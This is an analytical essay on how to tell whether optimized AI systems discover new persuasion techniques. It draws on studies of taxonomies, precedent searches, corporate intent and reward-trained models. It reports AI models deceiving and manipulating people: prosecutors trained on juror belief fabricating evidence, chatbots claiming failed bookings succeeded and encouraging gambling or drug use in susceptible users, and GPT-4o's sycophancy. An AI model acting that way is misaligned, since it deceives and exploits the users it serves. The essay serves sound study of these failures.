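*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) gives a language model eight strategies common in human persuasion, including scarcity, credibility and emotion, and asks it for the three main ones in each message. Suppose a persuader invented a technique that fitted none of the eight and used it in a tenth of its messages. The labelling model would still be asked for three of the eight. If it chose "emotion" as the closest match, the results would show more emotional appeals and no new technique. Longer lists, such as the 42 strategies in *Understanding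 and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), make finer distinctions but have the same defect. Because this method cannot identify new techniques, finding none is not evidence that there were none.

One remedy is to draw the categories from the data, though this can still miss new techniques. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers read conversations without a fixed list and wrote down 50 candidate strategies, so they could have recorded an unknown technique. Two trained raters then coded 141 conversations for all 50. The researchers kept the strategies that were coded reliably enough and grouped related ones, which left 25 strategies in 14 categories. This is sound practice for measuring common strategies. But a technique that nobody has described before is likely to be rare and hard to recognize, so raters will probably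 disagree about it, and it could be dropped as unreliable or merged with a familiar one.

Software can also propose the categories. *Change My View?* (2026) compares two lists of categories for labelling arguments in an online debating forum. One came from the research literature, and the other was drafted with a language model's help and edited by the authors. The lists shared the core categories, though the second predicted successful persuasion slightly better. Perhaps people in that forum argue in ways that scholars had already described. But the language model was also trained on scholars' work, so it may well describe an unfamiliar move in their terms.

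Another remedy is to keep the list and add a category for whatever doesn't fit. *Marketing of medicines in primary care* sorted 68 pieces of drug marketing into the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence and had to add an eighth category, emotional pressure, which appeared in 30.9% of the material. Emotional pressure is an old technique that the list had left out. An extra category therefore reveals new techniques, but it also collects every old one the list omitted, so somebody still has to look up each technique to see whether it is new.

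### Controlling for everything known

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan first find a signal that predicts how people respond, then control for every factor researchers already know about and see how much of the signal is left. This way, they don't have to name a technique at the start.

They studied how American judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, and trained a neural network to predict the decision from only the defendant's mug shot. Defendants in the quarter that the network rated most likely to be jailed were jailed more often than those in the lowest quarter, by 20.4 percentage points. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. The network was predicting the judges' behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that faces reveal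 who is dangerous.

A sceptic would say that the network had rediscovered race, age or good looks. In simplified form, the test of that objection is a regression:

decision = a + b·m + c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + error

Here m is the network's prediction, and the k's are the known factors. If the network has only rediscovered these factors, b should fall to about zero once they are in the equation. Ludwig and Mullainathan included age, sex, race and skin colour, along with four impressions that psychologists had studied: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, so it had rediscovered part of what was known, but b hardly shrank when they were included.

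They then allowed for knowledge that people haven't written down. They showed mug shots to volunteers, paid them for correctly guessing whom the judge had jailed, and added the guesses to the equation. The volunteers did somewhat better than chance, but the network's prediction remained predictive with their guesses included. This step is especially useful for persuasion, where so much knowledge is unwritten. An experienced copywriter can pick the winning headline without being able to explain why it will win, and the test can include that pick.

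After these checks, what remains is still only a number. To find out what it reflected, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to alter faces gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, and asked people what had changed. People noticed that some faces looked better groomed and that some looked fuller or heavier. Defendants with either feature were less likely to be jailed. Ludwig and Mullainathan claim only that earlier research had not identified these features as influences on such decisions, and that people's guesses did not capture them. Readers may still doubt that the grooming result is a discovery, since people are already told to tidy up before a court appearance.

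A leftover signal can also come from poor measurement of something old. Suppose that a network has learned only that headlines attract clicks by withholding a fact, and that researchers try to control for this with ratings from human coders. If 70% of the variation in the ratings reflects real withholding and 30% is random error, the control removes only 70% of the variation in withholding, and the remaining 30% looks like something that nobody knew. A regression that includes questions and negative words separately will also leave a signal if negative questions work unusually well, and whether that combination counts as new is the same question that the queen sacrifice raised. The test can also understate what is new, because a new tactic that usually accompanies an old one will partly disappear when researchers control for the old one.

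The Upworthy archive suits this approach better than mug shots do. A face may predict a judge's decision because it is correlated with something the judge learns in court, such as the defendant's homelessness. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to competing headlines for the same article, so a large difference in clicks must come from the packaging, except in the months with the caching fault. It is still hard to tell which feature of the packaging was responsible, because two headlines usually differ in several ways at once.

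Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their program, HypotheSAEs, breaks a large collection of texts into thousands of recurring features, picks out those that predict an outcome such as clicks, then has a language model describe each one in plain words, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". On real datasets, it found about twice as many statistically significant relationships as competing methods, and Movva and colleagues report that some of its findings about headlines were new.

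The program's features were new to research on headlines, which is an easier standard than being new to people who write them. Newspapers announced shocks in their headlines long before anyone analyzed the practice statistically. The last step also makes new features harder to identify, because a language model has to describe each feature in a short, familiar phrase, and a feature that no such phrase fits will get a poor description or none. A copywriter's guesses would be a better control than a list of published findings, as the volunteers' guesses were in the study of judges. If the program's features still predicted clicks after controlling for those guesses, they would at least be new to a professional.

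### Looking for the precedent itself

Someone has to search for an earlier case of a candidate technique, however it was found. Two well-known practices in online video show how such a search can go.

Television networks were trying to keep viewers from leaving between programmes in the 1990s, long before Netflix introduced its version of autoplay, Post-Play, in 2012. Remote controls had made it easy to change channels, and viewers tended to do so when a programme ended. In 1994 NBC began squeezing the closing credits into part of the screen, with promotional material beside them, and running straight into the next show. *Coping with Grazing*, a 1995 article by Eastman, Neal-Lunsford and Riggs, describes these faster transitions and takes its title from "grazing", the habit of wandering between channels.

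In both cases, the tactic is to remove the pause in which people decide whether to go on. The precedent covers only that tactic, because a network sent the same next programme to everyone, while a streaming service can choose one for each viewer and adjust the length of the countdown. Continuous playback itself is older still, since broadcast television always continued until someone switched it off. Video on demand made viewers choose each item, and autoplay then removed that choice.

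The second case is a method of testing children's videos that David Segal described in the *New York Times* in 2022. Moonbug, the company behind the cartoon *CoComelon*, showed a child an episode on one screen while a smaller screen nearby, which it called the Distractatron, played dull everyday scenes such as someone pouring coffee. An observer noted whenever the child looked at the smaller screen, and the company could then make that part of the episode more engaging.

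*Sesame Street* had used nearly the same test since the late 1960s, although to many readers it sounded like something only the age of the algorithm could have produced. As Malcolm Gladwell recounts in *The Tipping Point* (2000), the psychologist Ed Palmer sat children in front of an episode and placed beside it a slide projector that changed pictures every seven and a half seconds. Observers recorded when the children watched the programme and when they turned to the slides, and the producers revised segments that lost their attention, so people were doing the work of an optimizer. Besides attention, Palmer's colleagues tested whether children had learned anything.

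Both searches succeeded, and one success is enough. A single dated example from before the software existed refutes the claim that the tactic was new, provided that it matches at the right level. A search that finds nothing settles much less, because the result depends on how likely it was to find a precedent if there was one. Call that chance s, and let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the tactic really is new. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

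p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If p, the probability that a technique is new, is 0.1 before a search, then in a field like chess, where the search might find 95% of existing precedents, finding none raises that probability to 0.69. If the search would find only 30% of them, finding none raises it to just 0.14.

For persuasion, s is probably low, though nobody knows its value. Many practitioners left no notes or kept their methods from competitors, and surviving records often use other names for the same tactics. A search for "autoplay" in the trade press of 1994 would find nothing relevant, but a search for "credits" or "grazing" would find relevant material. It helps to describe a tactic by what it does to people before searching for it, and to ask people who did similar work in other trades. A researcher who reads only English will also miss most of what the world's salespeople wrote down.

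Researchers could estimate s by giving the searchers 20 tactics whose early examples are already on file, without telling them so, and counting how many of those examples they find. If they find 6, s is about 0.3 for tactics of that sort. Even that figure is probably too high for tactics in general, because all 20 test cases left a record.

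## How can a designer's intention be ruled out?

It is harder to prove that nobody chose a tactic than to prove that the tactic is old. One dated advertisement can prove a tactic's age, and anyone can search for one. Most of the evidence about intention is inside the company, and the people there can intend one thing without intending another.

### Four things a company may intend

Suppose a meditation app uses software to test the wording of its reminders, and a month later most users are getting "Sam has meditated today. Have you?" The company chose to send reminders, since engineers had to build them, and it chose to score them by the share of people who open the app within an hour. Whether anyone chose to shame people by comparing them with a friend depends on where the sentence came from. If a copywriter put it among the variants, a person chose that tactic and the testing only showed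 that it worked. Perhaps nobody chose it if a language model wrote the sentence after many rounds of testing.

Now suppose an analyst notices which reminder is winning and writes a memo saying that guilt brings people back, and the company leaves the reminder running. From then on the company intends the tactic, even though it didn't invent it. Keeping a tactic is easy to mistake for designing one, because someone who came up with the idea could have written the same memo. Whether the memo was written before or after the first guilt-based reminder went out usually shows whether the company designed the tactic or only kept it.

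Each kind of intention leaves different traces. The score appears in training code and managers' targets. Design documents normally state what a feature is for. For the tactic, the best evidence is an experiment log that lists every variant and who or what proposed it. For a trained model, investigators would also want the instructions that human raters followed and the example answers the model learned to imitate, since these may already contain the tactic. Dated messages about test results show what a company knew when it kept a feature or tactic. Testimony can help with any of these, but an engineer may not know what another team asked for.

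A designer can want to hook users without knowing how the software will end up doing it, so an interview that looks like a full confession may cover only some of the software's methods. In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) reports fieldwork between 2011 and 2016 with people who built music recommenders. The chief scientist of a personalized radio company told him that the service plays hits in a listener's first week to keep people coming back: "Get them addicted." The scientist was describing a score (people returning) and one tactic that a person chose (hits first). After the first week, "dozens and dozens" of smaller algorithms, run by several teams, shaped what people heard.

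Seaver also found that talk of hooking people was common in the trade. Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* (2014) taught companies to build habits, and a co-founder of Instagram is an alumnus of a Stanford laboratory founded in 1998 to study persuasion by computers. But the chief scientist wasn't deliberately citing Eyal. A designer can use an idea that everyone around them takes for granted without recording its source, so a missing design document is weak evidence that nobody chose the tactic.

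### Infinite scroll

Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page, which removes a pause in which people might stop. Television networks did the same when they squeezed their closing credits. Someone has to decide to build infinite scroll, because software that only ranks posts can't add it to an app.

An inventor and the companies that adopt the invention can have different purposes. Most accounts credit the interface designer Aza Raskin with inventing infinite scroll in 2006, and he has said that he did not set out to addict anyone. But Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook who built safety tools there, says in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that "Infinite scroll, autoplay were designed to increase the amount of time spent", and that nobody explored what harm the features might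 do. Béjar has become a public critic of the industry, and his account is a recollection rather than a dated document. Still, he and Raskin could both be right, since a feature designed to save users a click may later be adopted because it keeps them on the site longer.

Infinite scroll therefore fails the test of intent, whichever purpose came first. The posts in the scroll have to be judged separately, because a ranking system picks them.

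### What courts and regulators have put on record

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, this was the first trial anywhere of the theory that social media companies designed their platforms in ways that foreseeably cause compulsive use in young people. Her claim covered infinite scroll and autoplay, which people built, and algorithmic recommendation, in which people built the system but software selected each recommendation.

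Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so proving it does not require showing that anyone chose a particular tactic. A company can foresee that a design will cause compulsive use without knowing how. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* describes a negligence verdict. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, itself goes further and reads the evidence as showing that the companies engineered their products to be addictive and deployed them knowing the designs harmed users. That would mean the companies chose the features intending them to be addictive.

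Meta and Google contested the verdict, arguing that the First Amendment protects them and that Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected both arguments and found substantial evidence linking the plaintiff's harms to Meta. She also refused a new trial, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M. In July, AP (2026) reported that Meta had appealed, disputing the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

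A larger case opened in August in a federal court in Oakland, where 29 states had sued Meta. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states' lawyer told the jury Meta had spent years trying to hook children and had hidden what it knew about the harm, while Meta called its safety practices best in class. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on the stand. He objected to a lawyer's emphasis on how few people used a feature meant to encourage young users to take breaks, according to AP's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

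The next day, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the deal ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg's expected testimony. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on daily time limits for children and to send no push notifications during weekday school hours. These terms show which features the states cared about, but a settlement doesn't establish who chose those features or why. The second Los Angeles trial ended even earlier, when Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, before any witness testified (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

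In Europe, the question of who chose a feature hardly arises, because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Based partly on TikTok's internal data and documents, the preliminary findings were that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm people and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok immediately said it would contest the findings (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A second set of findings, on protecting minors, followed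 in July (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

The third set, in November, was about the recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Somebody had to build infinite scroll, but a recommender that counts viewing time could show a lonely teenager forty videos about loneliness without anyone at TikTok planning it, just because she watched the first few to the end.

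The proposed remedies reflect this difference. In February the Commission wanted features such as infinite scroll disabled over time. In November it asked TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*), which amounts to changing the score. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform is built. All three sets of findings are preliminary.

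The November case may still involve intention of the fourth kind. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), the Commission said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the same issues. If so, TikTok knew something about the effect and kept the system that produced it. But it had also added a "not interested" button, which the regulators consider ineffective. TikTok might have kept a profitable effect on purpose, or it might have believed the button would work. Dated messages about the button's test results could show which.

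### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies have published less under legal pressure, but OpenAI has described one accident in some detail. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

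In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals at once, and that the weight on each signal shapes the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

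Training could come to favor flattery without anyone asking for it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If they carry four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when the ratings carry one third of the weight, so a team that raised the weight to make the model more responsive to users could pass that point without noticing.

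OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, saying that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account explains how the signals were weighted, what the primary signal measured, or how much test users preferred the new model. Neither describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the cause much better.

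OpenAI clearly chose the score and chose to adjust the model's personality. The evidence that it did not choose flattery is fairly good. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and a company that wanted flattery would have had little reason to withdraw it so quickly. But both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in calling the episode an accident.

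Before the launch, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The expert testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery, so the launch doesn't amount to knowingly keeping the tactic. It does show that a company can trust a good test result over a human suspicion that is correct.

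Precedent easily rules out the GPT-4o episode as a new exploit, because flattery was already a stock example of a trap for people when Shakespeare wrote *Julius Caesar*. In a passage that Seaver reprints, Decius Brutus boasts that he can lure Caesar to the Capitol, since unicorns can be caught with trees, elephants with holes, and men with flattery. The update also made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, apparently amplifying a habit the model already had.

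### ChatGPT's teaser endings

Much less is known about a second habit, ending answers with a teaser for something further. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it was cutting back on these endings in GPT-5.3 Instant. According to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*, a summary by Particle.news, the release note mentions phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". Users on Reddit had complained that the endings were annoying and designed for engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

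The change came after the model's release. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026), promised a smoother style but did not mention teasers. One of its own sample answers, about baseball, ends with a teaser, an offer to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". GPT-5.2's answer to the same question ends with a similar offer, so the teasers did not begin with GPT-5.3.

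An offer of more help isn't automatically an exploit. In another sample from the same post, GPT-5.3 ends a reply about archery by offering to build a detailed trajectory model. The user knows what that would be and can decline it. The baseball offer is closer to a teaser because it hints at something interesting without saying what it is.

Neither the launch post nor the summary of the release note gives a cause for the teasers. The most obvious possibility is that OpenAI trained the model to prolong conversations. But human raters may have preferred answers that offered a next step, or somebody at OpenAI may have written an instruction to suggest one, which the model then applied too often. The model could also have learned the phrasing from clickbait on the web. An instruction would count at least partly as intent, while phrasing learned from clickbait would be recall. Outsiders can't choose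 between these explanations unless OpenAI publishes its instructions to raters, its reward signals and the frequency of teasers at each stage of training.

The tactic has an obvious precedent in the forward-referring headlines that Blom and Hansen catalogued, and "you'll never believe" closely matches their wording. A chatbot can promise something it hasn't written yet, whereas a headline writer holds back a fact that is already in the article. That difference is unlikely to make the tactic new, because a fortune-teller who hints at another revelation for more money does the same thing as the chatbot.

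OpenAI cut back on teasers after users complained, so it wanted fewer of them by then. We can infer little from this about whether anyone intended the habit when it first appeared.

### What outsiders can settle

Proving that nobody chose a tactic would not show whether the tactic is new. If OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is right, training on user ratings unintentionally produced flattery, which is a very old tactic.

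In many cases, outsiders can't rule out a designer's intention. As with a failed search for a precedent, finding nothing means little if the investigation was unlikely to find anything. Suppose the probability that a person chose the tactic starts at 0.5. An investigator who can read the experiment logs and question the staff might have an 80% chance of finding evidence of a deliberate choice if there was one, so finding nothing would lower the probability to 0.17. Someone with only press releases might have a 5% chance, so finding nothing would lower it only to 0.49. For the teasers, the public is close to the position of the person with only press releases. It knows more about GPT-4o, but OpenAI selected what to publish, and a company that had deliberately chosen flattery would have been very unlikely to say so.

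Courts can improve those chances by compelling companies to hand over documents and executives to testify under oath, but only until the parties settle. Regulators can also demand internal data, as the Commission did, but they may publish only a summary. Even full access would leave some doubt, because the person who first suggested a tactic may have done so aloud in a meeting, or may have been one of thousands of raters whose preferences a model learned.

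## How can optimization be shown to have produced the technique?

OpenAI could test whether users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering by retraining it without those ratings and comparing how often each version flattered users. An experiment like this doesn't require testimony about anyone's intentions.

### The ideal test

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on user ratings, and the chatbot starts telling people that hardly anyone else would have thought to ask their question. To find out whether the ratings caused this, researchers can train two copies of the original model with the same prompts, data and amount of training, but include the ratings in only one copy's score. If only that copy uses the line, the cause can't be the original model, the prompts or further training in general. Comparing the chatbot before and after training is a weaker test, because almost any further training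 changes a model's habits.

Researchers should also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the line appears in 1% of answers at the start, 5% halfway through and 30% at the end, it became more common as training progressed. A sudden jump between two versions could instead come from a bug or an edited instruction. A checkpoint saved before training also shows whether the model already used the line. If it did, training only amplified it.

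But a count of zero doesn't prove that a technique was absent. If researchers read n answers and find no example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), so a thousand answers without the line are compatible with a rate of one in 333. Rare behavior matters because training by trial and error can reward only what the model produces. If the original model uses the line once in 10,000 answers, a run that generates 100,000 answers will include about ten examples that training can build on. If the original model would use it once in ten million answers, the same run has only a 1% chance of including it, unless earlier stages of training make it more likely. If they do, training has reached something that the original model would almost never have produced.

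Random search helps to tell these cases apart. Researchers let the original model generate as many answers as the training run did and keep the highest-scoring ones. If the line is among them, picking from the original model's output was enough to find it.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used a control of this kind. They started with 35 short instructions for a debating model, such as "You invent data", and put them through 20 generations of selection. In each generation they dropped the weaker half and had a language model write variants of the rest. For the control, a language model wrote the same total number of instructions, 385, from a few random examples and without any selection. The selected instructions reached an average Elo rating of 544, against 412 for the control, a gap that corresponds to winning about 68% of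 debates. Repeated selection therefore improved the instructions more than extra attempts alone did. But the judge was a language model, and every variant stayed within one of seven categories of persuasion fixed in advance, so the experiment is better evidence that selection makes techniques more effective than that it produces new ones.

Training also involves chance, as the differences between AlphaZero's runs showed, so researchers should repeat it. A tactic that appears in one run out of ten may be an accident, while optimizing for the score tends to produce one that appears in nine. Published error bars often don't help, because they usually measure how much one trained model's answers vary, not how much separately trained models differ.

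The last part of the test is to try the technique on people who took no part in the training, because an optimizer trained on a surrogate may have found a flaw in the surrogate that people don't share. Ideally, the researchers would show people pairs of messages that differ only in the technique, since something else in an optimized model's messages may explain its success.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

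In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues carried out much of this test on language models instead of people. They turned 1,221 criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey (1674–1913) into games, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays the juror. The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1.

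The prosecutor's reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and f is a score for writing in the required format. If the juror moves from 0.10 to 0.85, the prosecutor earns 0.75 plus a little for format. Nothing in the reward depends on how the prosecutor changed the juror's mind, although the instructions did ask it to be honest.

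After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. In the 100 cases held back for testing, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so the trained prosecutors left the juror almost certain of guilt in nearly every case.

Wei and colleagues had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable and 11 misaligned. After training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The biggest increases were in giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and telling the juror what to believe. Against the stubborn juror, the prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterwards. In one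 case about a sailor's stolen bag, tried no later than 1913, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "A public-house surveillance video".

The count of inventions is fairly trustworthy because a claim counted only if it asserted a specific fact, such as a named person, an object or a date, that appeared nowhere in the evidence list. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the checking model's verdicts on the misaligned strategies in 30 games (κ = 0.81, which corrects for chance agreement). However, the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own. The 30 games also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, so the reviewers checked no games from the models that invented the most.

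Wei and colleagues then asked which strategies went with success, using 8,800 games. A simple correlation would mislead, because some cases have stronger evidence than others and some combinations of model and prompt are more persuasive whatever strategy they use. They therefore subtracted both effects from the juror's final belief y, and from an indicator x that equals 1 if the strategy appeared and 0 if it didn't:

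adjusted y = y − (effect of model and prompt) − (effect of case)

adjusted correlation = Corr(adjusted x, adjusted y)

For example, if a model and prompt would normally bring the juror to 0.80 in a particular case, a game that ends at 0.90 counts as +0.10. Misrepresentation, telling the juror what to believe, and false information had some of the highest adjusted correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early) also had positive correlations, so the reward favored honest strategies as well as dishonest ones. These are only correlations, however, and a more forceful argument may contain more strategies of every kind but persuade for some other reason.

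Two comparisons suggest that the reward, rather than further training alone, increased the misconduct. When the researchers gave the prosecutors definitions of the 11 misaligned strategies and forbade them, training on belief alone soon brought the strategies back. When they kept those instructions and also subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy, misaligned strategies fell by more than half. The penalized prosecutors also became less persuasive than the unpenalized ones.

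As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, so they may have been losing track of the evidence rather than learning that lying works. Wei and colleagues tested this by training prosecutors to detect inventions. The prosecutors learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

All this is good evidence that optimization amplified the strategies, but not that it discovered any of them. The prosecutors were already inventing evidence before training began, and people gave false testimony long before the Old Bailey existed. The audit used a closed taxonomy, so it would have missed any tactic that wasn't listed, and the researchers say their taxonomy does not cover every form of misaligned persuasion.

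The juror was also a poor stand-in for a person. It was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. A juror that has to believe every exhibit will reward a prosecutor for inventing more of them, whereas a human juror might have doubted the surveillance video.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In the Old Bailey games, every juror of a given type had the same weakness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users who differed from one another. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the chatbot to produce more conversations like the top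 group and fewer like the bottom one.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had safety training and had mostly behaved well. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip or a restaurant, but the booking tool always failed with an error the users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Putting people off a purchase is an old tactic, but nobody had suggested it to the chatbot as a replacement for lying; training led the chatbot to it when the filter blocked the easier option.

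In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and others didn't. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An ordinary before-and-after comparison could easily miss this. If a behavior rises from 0% to 80% among 2% of users, its overall rate rises to only 1.6%. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

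Notes in the chatbot's memory described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it. Any model trained on text about confidence tricksters could already have learned that such people are easy to exploit, so this result alone doesn't show that the search found the connection. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the two groups differed only in their favorite color. For example, a susceptible user might have a lucky red armband, and another user a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" made a safety-trained model more careful.

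The chatbot could not have learned from any book or website that people who like red are easier to manipulate, because that was true only in the experiment. It must have learned the connection through optimization, which makes this the clearest case here of a model learning something that it could not have recalled. But it learned only whom to target. To manipulate those people, it used the old tactic of encouraging them to do what they already wanted to do.

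Researchers could plant a strange tactic in the same way. For instance, they could create simulated users who give in whenever a message mentions a river, and see whether the chatbot starts mentioning rivers. If it did, that would show that the search can find a tactic nobody has written about, but not that real people have that weakness.

Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about real chatbots. The simulated users were designed to reward manipulation. In some conversations, a harmful action led to a good experience and so to better ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Their error bars reflect variation among conversations, not among training runs. However, they found similar behavior in models of three sizes from another family, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

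### Two field experiments at Meta

Meta has run the comparison on real audiences. From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama, Meta's click-trained ad writer, with 17,217 advertisers, while 17,632 others had the imitation model. Average click-through rates were roughly 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model. The relative gain was 6.7%, but the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

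Nobody has publicly identified how the wording changed. Jiang and colleagues report clicks and the number of ads, but don't analyze how AdLlama's text differed from the imitation model's. Meta could find out without another trial by giving both models the same thousand advertisements and comparing what they write.

Some of the gain may not come from more persuasive wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from when favoring the versions that perform best. The wording that people saw had passed through two further selections, one by the advertisers and one by the delivery system.

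The surrogate makes an unfamiliar technique even less likely. It learned from about seven million pairs of ads written by people, so it had little basis for giving a high score to an approach that no advertiser had tried. It correctly predicted which of two new ads drew more clicks only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If training went on too long, the surrogate's scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used a second surrogate and a small number of human ratings to stop before that point. They suggest that a system that learned from live responses to its own ads might discover new trends.

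Another Meta team did identify what changed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to a predicted "Love" reaction, the heart that users can attach to a message. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively, than the version with a weight of 0. The smaller gain is uncertain (p = 0.034), particularly because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

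The optimized chatbots sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of messages at zero weight, 2.0% at the middle weight and 2.8% at the highest. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

Han and colleagues traced the habit of saying goodbye to their training data. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Optimizing for hearts then made the model say goodbye more often. This amplification of an existing phrase is unusually well documented, because the rate of goodbyes rises with the weight given to hearts in training and the researchers found a plausible source. They don't show that saying goodbye leads users to give more hearts, since the cheerful tone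 could account for the whole gain.

Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the reward. Training on one measure of user approval made Meta's chatbot close conversations, so training on approval doesn't necessarily make a model prolong them. This makes it harder to guess where ChatGPT's teaser endings came from.

### Ruling out recall

Even a perfect comparison of models with and without optimization can't rule out that the technique came from the human text both models learned from. That text includes sales manuals, political speeches, love letters and many accounts of fraud. Optimizing for persuasion can bring out a tactic the model had learned but seldom used, and the tactic would then appear only in the optimized model.

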